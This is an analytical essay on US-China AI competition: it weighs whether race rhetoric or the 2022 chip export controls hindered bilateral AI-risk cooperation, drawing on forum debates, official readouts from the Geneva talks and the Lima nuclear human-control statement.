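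In one comment, a user whom a reply identifies as Habryka wrote that a substantial share of the policy staff close to Open Philanthropy had been hawkish on China for years. The commenter had also heard that several key leaders "basically agreed with the China part" of Aschenbrenner's essay, but described these claims as mostly rumour, put the chance that they were true at about 50%, and asked senior people to clarify their positions. The commenter was more confident, at about 80%, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had long been hawkish and that the company had justified its work on more capable AI partly by the need to beat China. That claim was also second-hand, though the commenter had heard it from many people.

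The user Dicentra remembered things differently, writing that people in Washington knew CSET as "very anti-escalatory towards China" and that CSET set out in its early research to show that Chinese AI was less advanced than officials believed. According to Dicentra, effective altruists supported that research because they thought false fears were making an arms race more likely. This is one pseudonymous user's recollection and cites no documents, but the CSET papers on Chinese weakness are consistent with it.

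Habryka and Dicentra disagreed less about what CSET had done than about whether export controls were hawkish. Habryka acknowledged that Toner had written a good deal against hawkishness, but he considered the controls a central example of it because everything he had read in their favour was about beating China. Dicentra thought their effect on escalation was ambiguous. Some supporters had liked the controls because they slowed China without directly bringing the United States closer to AGI. Dicentra accepted that some of these people were trying to establish "overwhelming dominance over China", though not by investing heavily in AI.

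People disagree about what counts as racing. Someone who fears AGI no matter who builds it can believe that slowing China gives everyone more time, and so support export controls on chips without wanting the United States to speed up. The Chinese government had no good way to tell this motive from a wish to win, and little reason to care, since its companies lost access to the same chips either way.

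Commenters in the thread also remembered the views of ordinary effective altruists differently. MichaelDickens saw a fairly strong consensus that arms races are bad. AGB recalled that arguments for beating China were the mainstream position just before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and cited a post that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that year. Alexander called China the biggest problem with trying to slow AI through regulation, and said an agreement with Beijing "sounds really hard". But he wrote that when he said this to people who worked on AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people want, and he conceded the point. So at least some people working on AI policy were still defending the idea of an agreement in 2022, when hawkish views were supposedly most common.

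### Who started the narrative

It is hard to blame these researchers for the race narrative itself, given when it emerged. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described race rhetoric as already increasing in late 2017, before Congress created the NSCAI and CSET opened. Russian President Vladimir Putin said that year that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and CNAS found that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals by April 2019.

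In *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024), Cambridge researcher Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race is deeply racialised, and that earlier critics had paid little attention to this. She links it to the "clash of civilizations", the idea that the main conflicts in world politics are between cultures, and to a long history of anti-Chinese rhetoric in the United States. An essay published by the AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about the "competition of values" described by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). It accepts that concerns about Chinese surveillance are urgent, but argues that the NSCAI's report made conflict between two civilisations seem inevitable and just.

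The commissioners could reply that they objected to one-party rule, and that Schmidt and Work also worried about technology fuelling extremism in America. This is a fair defence of what they meant, but it answers McInerney less well, because she asks why such language resonates with its audience. Her argument is difficult to test against official documents, because few officials would put a racial motive in writing. If she is right, the rhetoric does more damage than a mistaken estimate of Chinese AI would, because new evidence can correct an estimate but would not easily change the perception of a civilisation as a permanent opponent.

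Washington may also have influenced the researchers. One commenter in the forum thread guessed that people mostly became hawkish after they started working in the capital, where being seen as pro-China is "just very costly". Someone who believed that AI would be very powerful but saw no urgency in beating China to it would have had trouble finding an audience. The commenter was unsure, but the guess fits the broad hostility to China among both parties in Congress.

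The researchers have a stronger claim to have originated the policy than the race language. American regulators were already holding back China's chip industry, but two years before the October 2022 rules, CSET staff argued in detail that restricting chips was the best way to slow Chinese AI, and some of them then joined the government. The first link in the critics' argument is therefore fairly strong as a claim about policy, though weak as a claim about language. Without CSET, US officials would almost certainly still have described AI as a race with China, but they might have taken longer to settle on chip restrictions as the way to win.

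## The chip export controls of October 2022

The October 2022 rules were meant to stop China from buying the chips that train large AI models and from making comparable chips itself. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued them on 7 October. They applied to the whole country, whereas earlier restrictions had mostly targeted particular Chinese companies and institutes. Some of the earlier restrictions had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. One of the targets, the National University of Defense Technology, kept getting the processors through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them.

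### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to sell China any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for processing power. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 4,800. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China in the AI race* (2023) reported that the restricted chips included Nvidia's A100.

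Training a large AI model takes many chips working together, so fast connections between chips matter much more in a data centre than in a single computer. CSIS concluded that the White House wanted to restrict chips for data centres and supercomputers while leaving China free to buy powerful chips for machines such as video game consoles.

Companies could apply for a licence, but the Bureau would presume denial for most applications, so the requirement was close to a ban in practice. It also covered chips made outside the United States with American technology. The Trump administration had used this method in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as McGuire, the former National Security Council official, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. The Biden administration extended it from Huawei to China as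 a whole.

Other parts of the rules restricted the equipment that China would need to make advanced chips. CSIS gives the thresholds:

| Type of chip | Equipment restricted for making |
|---|---|
| Logic chips, which process data | Chips at about 16 nanometres or below (lower numbers are more advanced) |
| DRAM, or short-term memory | Chips at 18 nanometres or below |
| NAND, or long-term memory | Chips with 128 layers or more |

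SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year. The rules therefore threatened existing Chinese production, and CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories make chips at these levels.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia soon sold Chinese customers a version of the A100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the speed condition and added a limit based on performance density, which measures processing power relative to a chip's size. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he wishes they had used that measure from the start. In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Nvidia could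 still legally sell China the H20, another chip it had designed to stay within the limits.

The Biden administration took its last major step a week before it left office in January 2025. It announced quotas and licence requirements for chip sales to all but America's closest allies, partly to stop smuggling into China, according to TIME's *Why Biden Is Rushing to Restrict AI Chip Exports*. McGuire says the Trump administration chose not to enforce these rules.

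### Weapons, surveillance and the American lead

The Bureau justified the 2022 rules partly on military grounds. It wrote that advanced chips and supercomputers were "enabling military modernization, including the development of weapons of mass destruction". It said China was using them to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to make military decisions faster. American officials already had this concern in 2015, when they blacklisted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers that they believed China used for nuclear weapons work. Those four were among the 28 Chinese organisations that faced wider restrictions under the 2022 rules.

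Weapons design does not explain a ban on the whole country, because it takes relatively few chips. Tarun Chhabra, then the National Security Council's senior director for technology, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that nuclear modelling was the easiest use for people to understand in 2022, but that it did not happen on a scale that export controls would affect. CSIS gives a better military explanation: under its policy of military-civil fusion, China makes the best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so American officials could not assume that a chip sold to a civilian company would stay there. The Intel case suggests that their concern was justified.

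The Bureau also said that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". The Biden administration had already raised this subject in July 2021, when Sullivan spoke of surveillance systems built to "monitor, punish, and condition behavior at scale" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2021). The concern was probably sincere, but the chip thresholds were poorly suited to it. Facial recognition cameras can run on chips far weaker than the A100, and the rules still let China buy those chips. Export controls designed mainly to protect Chinese citizens would have concentrated on the police and the companies that supply them.

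Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, expressed the wish to stay ahead most clearly in a speech three weeks before the rules came out. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he rejected the older practice of staying only a couple of generations ahead and said that in advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), the law firm Covington treated the speech as a preview of the rules.

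Sullivan's aim of a lead "as large as possible" went beyond the two-generation lead that the National Security Commission on AI had recommended, because it set no point at which the United States could stop. Sullivan never used the word "race" in the speech, but his aim comes close to race framing because any Chinese progress counts as an American loss.

Neither the speech nor the Bureau's statement of reasons mentions AGI. The officials' later accounts differ on how much AGI mattered. Buchanan says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions" and made sense on other grounds. Chhabra says the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022. McGuire recalls a theory that AI would improve very quickly as developers used more computing power, perhaps until models could think as well as people. He says some colleagues were certain of this, while he thought it a strong possibility. He adds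 that everyone considered the controls worthwhile either way.

These accounts are compatible if the officials feared a Chinese lead in powerful AI without all expecting AGI. They are recollections from 2025 and 2026, after ChatGPT's success had made an early bet on AI look wise. Chhabra now works for Anthropic, which supports export controls, and Buchanan advises it, so both have some reason to defend the policy. But Chhabra's admission about nuclear modelling is easier to believe because it weakens the official case he helped to make. The public justification probably understated how much the rules were about AI.

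By January 2025, as TIME reported, the argument that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage was public. It can help explain the later restrictions, but it is a much weaker explanation for those of 2022.

### The officials behind the rules

Buchanan names a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI: Chhabra, McGuire, Saif Khan, Teddy Collins and himself. Jason Matheny, who like Khan had come from CSET, also worked in the White House, and Buchanan remembers him asking how many other technologies offered a similar opportunity. In mid-2021 Sullivan set up a directorate for advanced chips and other new technology, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Slashdot's *Who's Winning America's 'Tech War' With China?*

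The group had worked out its case before it took office. In a 2020 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan argued that American policymakers should worry less about data and more about computing power. He found further support that year in a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues showing that language models improved predictably as developers used more computing power to train them. The group then spent 2021 and 2022 persuading the rest of the government. Buchanan recalls someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory but "what we're doing here is practice".

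This supports much of Triolo's account of the controls. ChatGPT came out the month after the rules, and few people outside the AI companies had expected such rapid progress, so without this group Washington might well have waited until 2023 or later to impose controls.

It is harder to show that the group caused the policy alone. Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope", as Buchanan puts it, but he had to approve the plan and weigh it against other concerns. The Commerce Department then had to write and enforce the rules. Alan Estevez, who then ran the Bureau, had spent his career in defence, according to The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026). The legal tool came from the Trump administration's campaign against Huawei. Sullivan says in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that Trump's officials started the technology restrictions and that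 Biden's "built it out into a full strategy".

The group also did not get everything it wanted. Buchanan, who calls his own view "maximalist", would have preferred tougher action on chipmaking equipment. The administration instead negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines. His interviewer notes that sales of such equipment to China doubled after the controls began.

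The interviews also don't show that fear of AI itself led to the rules. Buchanan, Chhabra and McGuire mostly talk about national power: cyber operations, military planning and economic strength. McGuire previously worked on nuclear arms control and Buchanan on hacking. Researchers did influence the policy, as critics say, but they argued much as other national security officials would have. They differed mainly in taking AI seriously earlier.

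### What Chinese officials objected to

The best-known Chinese complaint from these years was about American actions. According to Slashdot's excerpt from WIRED, Xi warned Biden in a spring 2024 phone call that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States kept trying to hold back its technological development. Chinese officials also raised American restrictions at the Geneva talks on AI soon afterwards, and their ministries objected to the chip rule of 16 November 2026. The complaint about race language came from an unnamed participant at a meeting in Shanghai. If rhetoric was the main obstacle to AI talks, Chinese officials should have complained about it at least as much as about the controls.

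China also has older grievances about blacklisting. Chhabra thinks the first Trump administration's actions against Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, convinced Beijing that it could not safely depend on American technology. If he is right, much of the mistrust predates October 2022. But this is an American official's interpretation of Chinese motives, and it shifts some of the responsibility away from rules he worked on.

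The objections support the chip-controls explanation only somewhat better than the race-framing one. Xi complained about restrictions on Chinese technology in general and did not say they ruled out talks on AI risk. The Chinese delegation still went to Geneva to discuss AI risk with the United States within weeks of his warning.

### Whether the controls caused the reluctance

The dates don't show that the controls prevented talks. China was resisting a strategic security dialogue long before October 2022, so some of the reluctance must have had another cause. China also continued to cooperate after the controls began. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, about two weeks after the Bureau tightened its rules, and agreed to the joint position on AI and nuclear weapons a year later.

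The controls may have done more damage to harder kinds of cooperation. If the United States proposed a cap on the computing power that either country could use to train an AI system, Chinese officials would have to wonder whether the cap was a safety measure or another way to preserve "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan had publicly stated the second aim, and the controls made it more credible because they put American companies' sales at risk. Nvidia alone accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022, according to an estimate that CSIS cites.

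Beijing may also have been less offended by the controls than it claimed, and may have used them mainly as a bargaining demand. Its behaviour in 2025 partly fits this view. After Trump began a trade war, China retaliated effectively and he backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The two countries then agreed a truce and held a series of summits. During the same period, chip restrictions became much more negotiable. Trump publicly discussed selling China a weaker version of Nvidia's powerful B300 chip, and a former official quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) said that export controls "aren't in vogue".

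China's response to the concessions is harder to explain as bargaining. In January 2026 Washington stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, write that Beijing reportedly planned to approve purchases only in exceptional cases. They attribute this to Chinese industrial policy, since buying fewer American chips helps Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may have wanted an end to the restrictions as a matter of principle, or access to chipmaking equipment, more than it wanted the chips themselves. But Beijing is unlikely to have refused AI talks mainly because it couldn't buy chips if it planned to turn most of them down once they were on offer.

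Race framing helped produce the controls, so the two cannot be fully separated. The Bureau cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the belief that America had to keep the largest possible lead helps explain why the rules covered a whole country. But Washington also had other reasons to restrict chips. CSIS lists Chinese espionage, forced technology transfer, repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and violations of existing export controls. Without the race framing, the United States would probably still have tightened controls on supercomputing and on particular Chinese companies, but it might not have tried to hold back Chinese AI as a whole, at least not in 2022.

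Later events also show that race language and export restrictions can move in opposite directions. The 2022 rules were severe, but the government justified them in technical terms, citing weapons and surveillance. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House declared a race for global dominance. That same month, it reversed a three-month-old ban on the H20 chip. Buchanan adds that the plan called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which the administration had not imposed by late 2025.

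The two governments then reached several agreements in 2026, including the one on an AI dialogue, while the race language continued and some chip restrictions loosened. We would expect this if Beijing cared more about American actions than American words. The trade truce also changed tariffs and the general tone of the relationship, so we can't isolate the effect of the looser chip restrictions. The agreements are still among the better evidence against the view that race framing alone kept the two countries apart.

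### The defenders' case

Defenders of the controls can point out that Sullivan, who announced the policy of keeping as large a lead as possible, also started the Biden administration's AI risk dialogue with China. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he argues for "managed competition", in which the two countries "compete like hell" but keep enough guardrails to avoid conflict. He doubts that any grand bargain could end the competition. On this view, the controls and the talks are parts of one policy, much as the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while building more of them.

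The comparison with the Cold War is fair for talks and incident channels, which don't require either country to give up an advantage. It is less convincing for a limit on AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits when their arsenals were roughly equal, whereas the purpose of the chip controls is to keep China behind.

Another defence is that the controls give the United States time. Buchanan says this is the best argument for them, but that if America wastes the time "we get zero points". He was talking mainly about getting the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI. Someone more worried about AI risk could make the same argument about safety research or diplomacy, since a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind. But the American lead may not be that large. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire, put it at three to six months,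 and McGuire acknowledged that Chinese companies could still legally train their models on American cloud services.

The controls could also give Washington leverage, because China wants the chips they restrict. McGuire notes that Chinese AI companies consistently complain about a shortage of computing power, and he expects the shortage to hurt more as the most advanced models need more chips. Chhabra thinks there is almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own chips, so any leverage is temporary.

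To use this leverage, an American government would have to offer to relax the controls in return for something, which is difficult if it wants to keep the lead as large as possible. The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until its final week. Trump was much more willing to make deals, but the published terms for H200 sales had little to do with AI risk. According to Esposito and Sergi, the chips had to be tested in the United States, sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, and the US Treasury would collect a 25% tariff on each shipment.

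## The official talks of 2023 and 2024

The Biden administration opened talks with China on AI risk while still tightening its chip controls. Between November 2023 and November 2024, the two governments signed an international declaration on AI safety, supported each other's resolutions at the United Nations, met once in Geneva and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Both governments complained about each other in public, so the records of these meetings are good evidence of what the negotiators saw as obstacles to cooperation.

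### Bletchley and Woodside, November 2023

Britain invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, which it hosted at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. Some British politicians objected. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak defended the invitation, saying that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Truss's argument presented China as a threat but did not use race framing. China still sent a vice-minister and signed the summit's declaration alongside the United States.

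The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration acknowledged risks to human rights, privacy and fairness, as well as possible catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. China was a signatory, so it accepted in writing that people might lose control of AI systems, six months before a meeting in Geneva where its officials reportedly treated the same idea as academic. The signature may not have meant much, since the declaration was not binding and a government can accept a phrase in a text with more than two dozen signatories without planning to act on it. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese government did not join the intergovernmental statement, but Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the companies' safety pledges.

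Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan says that he and his Chinese counterpart had prepared a proposal for the two presidents to order talks on AI risk. The presidents accepted it but agreed on little else about AI. The White House announced the resulting talks the following May in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), which said of the Woodside meeting only that both leaders had noted the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. There had been rumours of a more concrete outcome, according to CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), but the leaders only promised a working group.

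*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) later gave a more ambitious account of the summit, in which Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, appear to have been serious about setting up a "red phone" for AI emergencies. Sullivan told the paper that both men seemed to understand in private that AI required some cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans did. The article came out in May 2026, as the Trump administration was exploring an emergency channel, which may have affected how people remembered 2023. If the account is accurate, the leaders were considering an incident channel almost three years before their governments agreed to create one.

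### Preparations and the UN resolutions

The two governments took six months to arrange the first meeting. The journalist Mark Magnier reported that Sullivan and Wang talked for nine hours in Bangkok in January 2024 and made progress on starting an AI dialogue in the spring. By late April, CNAS saw little progress in defining the working group. It recommended that the two countries start with civilian subjects, such as sharing standards for testing AI systems, because they could speak more candidly if the talks had no security implications. But the governments' only joint statement on AI that year was about nuclear weapons.

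The United States and China found it easier to cooperate at the UN General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which China co-sponsored along with more than 100 other countries. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build up their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. Both passed without a vote. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and neither of these covered military AI, so supporting them committed each government to very little.

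Rivalry may even have helped, because Washington and Beijing were both courting developing countries and neither had much to gain by opposing a resolution that promised those countries benefits from AI. A similar motive helped bring the Americans to Geneva. A US official told the South China Morning Post (2024) that much of the world would find Washington's approach to AI more credible if the US appeared to be engaging seriously with China on safety.

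### The Geneva meeting

The two governments disagreed about the agenda before they met on 14 May 2024. The White House said the delegations would discuss how each government understood and sought to address the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese foreign ministry, as quoted in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), added global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which left room for a complaint about chips. A White House official quoted in Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* said the goals were limited to risk and safety and did not include any major deal. American officials also ruled out bargaining over technology restrictions, which one told the South China Morning Post were "not up for negotiation".

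Each government published a summary, or readout, after the meeting. The table compares the White House readout with the Chinese one. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese text in official English, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has a fuller translation.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
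| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department; no Chinese leader named | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North American and Oceanian department, as co-chair with Center and Chhabra |
| American agencies | White House, State Department, Commerce Department | National Security Council, State Department, Commerce Department |
| Chinese agencies | Foreign Ministry, Ministry of Science and Technology, National Development and Reform Commission, Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office | The same six |
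| Subject | AI risk and safety | The risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
| Main points | AI has to be safe, secure and trustworthy for developed and developing countries to benefit from it | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair; the UN should be the main channel for governing it |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" against China in AI |
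| Next step | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition responsibly | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two governments' general principles were quite similar. The American delegation used the language of the UN resolution that China had co-sponsored two months earlier, and the Chinese delegation also wanted AI to be safe. The governments differed more over where to discuss AI. Washington wanted a direct channel with Beijing, while Beijing offered to talk to Washington as one member of a wider international community.

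Each government stated its complaint in a single sentence, without details. The official English version of the Chinese complaint is somewhat harsher than other translations. It uses "repression", while Geopolitechs and the Associated Press, in PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, use "pressure".

The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, and *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) says none were expected. The delegations found some common ground on nuclear weapons, though neither government mentioned it in its readout. According to The Japan Times (2024), about nine officials from each country stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer starting a nuclear war.

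Later American accounts of the meeting were much more negative. Four people who attended told The Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Those high hopes are hard to reconcile with what officials said before the meeting, so the disappointment may have grown in hindsight. Sullivan (2026) gives a more favorable account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He agrees that the session had no significant results, but says the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

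One common explanation is that the two countries sent the wrong people to the talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, give much the same account.

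The lists of agencies only partly support this explanation. A diplomat who specialised in relations with the United States led China's delegation, but the delegation also included the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI in China, and two technology ministries. The lists don't show whether those agencies sent technical experts.

The American delegation was also less purely technical than these accounts suggest. Chhabra had helped to create the October 2022 chip rules, and the Commerce Department enforced them. Chinese officials who wanted to complain about the controls could therefore complain to the people responsible for them. They also had some reason to be suspicious when someone who had helped to create the rules proposed talking about the dangers of advanced AI. Sullivan told The Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to limit a capability as "a trap".

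### Why there was no second round

China and the United States agreed to hold a second round of AI talks when Sullivan visited Wang near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024, as Lim (2024) reported in *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. The Chinese press release included the same commitment, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control about six weeks earlier, so Beijing evidently treated AI differently, at least that summer.

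But the second round never took place, and the accounts give different reasons for different periods. In the autumn, the main reason was probably the American election. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Stars and Stripes (2024) during Sullivan's visit that the Chinese were "in a holding pattern" because they knew a new administration would take office in January. A government that expects new negotiators within months has little reason to start a technical discussion with the old ones, whether or not anyone in Washington has called AI a race.

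After January 2025, it was up to Trump whether to continue the talks. Sullivan told The Times that he had urged the incoming team to do so, but that they were "far more laissez-faire" and did not seem particularly interested. By his account, Washington let the talks lapse. Sullivan has a motive to blame his successors, and he never says they formally rejected a second meeting. Still, his account fits what Trump's officials were saying at the time. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

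Vance's statement combines race framing with a dislike of regulation, and either could have discouraged his colleagues from holding talks on AI safety. An administration that considers AI safety a pretext for holding companies back would probably not seek talks about it even with Britain or Japan. Sullivan's word "laissez-faire" suggests that the dislike of regulation played a part. The critics can reply that race framing made safety seem dispensable. The two motives are hard to separate, but Vance's statement makes this lapse stronger evidence for the critics than anything that happened in Geneva.

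China may also have wanted concessions that Washington would not make. Singer mentions a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and says it was right to reject such a deal in 2024. If Chinese officials came to Geneva mainly to win relief from the controls, a second meeting with the same American position would have offered them little. But they agreed to one three months after hearing that position in person.

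### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan said this was the first time the two countries had made such a statement. To him, the danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI.

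The idea was at least 17 months old by then. In June 2023 Sullivan had suggested keeping "a human in the loop" for nuclear command as a possible measure for the nuclear powers, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He wrote in January 2026 that the negotiation with China took "more than a year", but said "nearly a year" on PBS a month later. The difference is small, but Lima came a year and a day after Woodside, so if the longer figure is right, negotiators were already discussing the sentence before Woodside. That might explain the rumours of an AI agreement there.

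Sullivan gives two reasons for the delay. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so accepting it would publicly separate China from Russia. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also describes months of reported resistance. At the Lima briefing, a reporter pointed out that China had refused only that autumn to sign an international text with a similar commitment at a conference on military AI in Seoul (a separate event from the Seoul safety summit in May). Sullivan declined to say why China had changed its position.

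Some of the work probably took place in a smaller group. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two countries had a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. He considers such narrow groups a better start than broad dialogues, which in his experience tend to turn into an airing of grievances.

The statement covers only the final decision to use a nuclear weapon. It doesn't define human control or restrict the use of AI in earlier steps, such as detecting a missile launch, analysing intelligence or recommending targets. A president who ordered a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would still be complying with the statement. It also sets no rules for conventional weapons, or for the risk that an advanced civilian system might escape human control, which the American delegation had gone to Geneva to discuss.

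These omissions partly explain why nobody asked for inspections. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country already wanted humans to make the decision, for its own reasons, and would have kept to that policy whatever the other did. In their view, the governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy itself. If neither country's restraint depended on the other's, neither needed proof that the other was complying. By contrast, a country that capped the computing power used to train its AI systems would be giving up something valuable, and would want to know that its rival had done the same.

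However, the National Security Commission on AI had recommended such a pledge because it thought each country's restraint depended partly on trusting its rivals. If so, a pledge that nobody can check offers only limited reassurance. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) credits the statement with reducing fears that the major nuclear powers might automate their launch decisions. It probably did reduce them a little, because breaking a head of state's public promise is embarrassing, but nobody outside the two militaries would know if the promise were broken.

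The statement was also a weak signal of commitment because neither country gave up anything it wanted to keep. China did make a small diplomatic sacrifice by separating itself from Russia's position. That makes the statement slightly better evidence of Chinese interest in AI risk than China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, which had many signatories and much broader wording.

*Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, reasonably calls the results of the year's talks modest and the Lima agreement the most significant of them. Former officials seem to consider nuclear risk an unusually promising topic. Kimmel asked seven Americans who had taken part in official talks with China to rate 12 possible topics for an AI dialogue, and nuclear risk was one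 of only two that they thought had a better than even chance of meaningful progress. The sample is tiny, and because the respondents knew that the Lima talks had succeeded, their ratings are not independent evidence that such an agreement had always been feasible.

On the four levels of cooperation used here, Bletchley, the two UN resolutions and Lima all count as joint statements, although only Lima was an agreement between the two countries alone. Geneva does not count as regular talks because it happened only once. The two governments did not set up an incident channel or agree to a verified limit that year. They therefore agreed on shared wording, which is harder than holding regular talks, but never established regular talks. Such talks may need more sustained political interest than a single sentence that officials can finish before an election, because they have to continue after it.

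### What each side blamed

Chinese officials mostly complained about US chip controls. They did so in Geneva, and Xi raised the controls in his opening remarks in Lima. According to a reporter at the briefing, he referred to the "small yard, high fence", the Biden administration's name for its policy of tightly restricting a narrow set of technologies. Xi agreed to the nuclear statement at the same meeting, so the controls weren't enough to prevent a joint statement of this kind.

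Chinese commentators outside the government made similar arguments. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May 2026 that discussing high-end chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Neither government's readout from Geneva names race rhetoric as an obstacle, and the participants' later accounts of the meeting do not mention it.

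By the stated-reasons test, chip controls therefore explain the difficulties of these two years better than race framing does, but the result is not clear-cut. The charge of "hegemony" and the suspicion that American safety proposals are a trap both concern what Washington wants as well as what it does. If Chinese officials interpreted Sullivan's safety proposals in light of his 2022 aim of keeping the largest possible lead in chips, then the thinking behind race framing also hindered cooperation, even though they complained only about the controls.

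The Americans blamed China's lack of interest in extreme risks. Sullivan told The Times that Chinese leaders were "not as AGI-pilled" as Americans, meaning less convinced that AGI was near and would change everything, and so saw loss of control as abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, doubts that China was so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its dangers. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. If he is right, Chinese officials may have played down the risks in Geneva as a negotiating position. Either way, the American accounts support Chinese policy as the explanation more than race framing.

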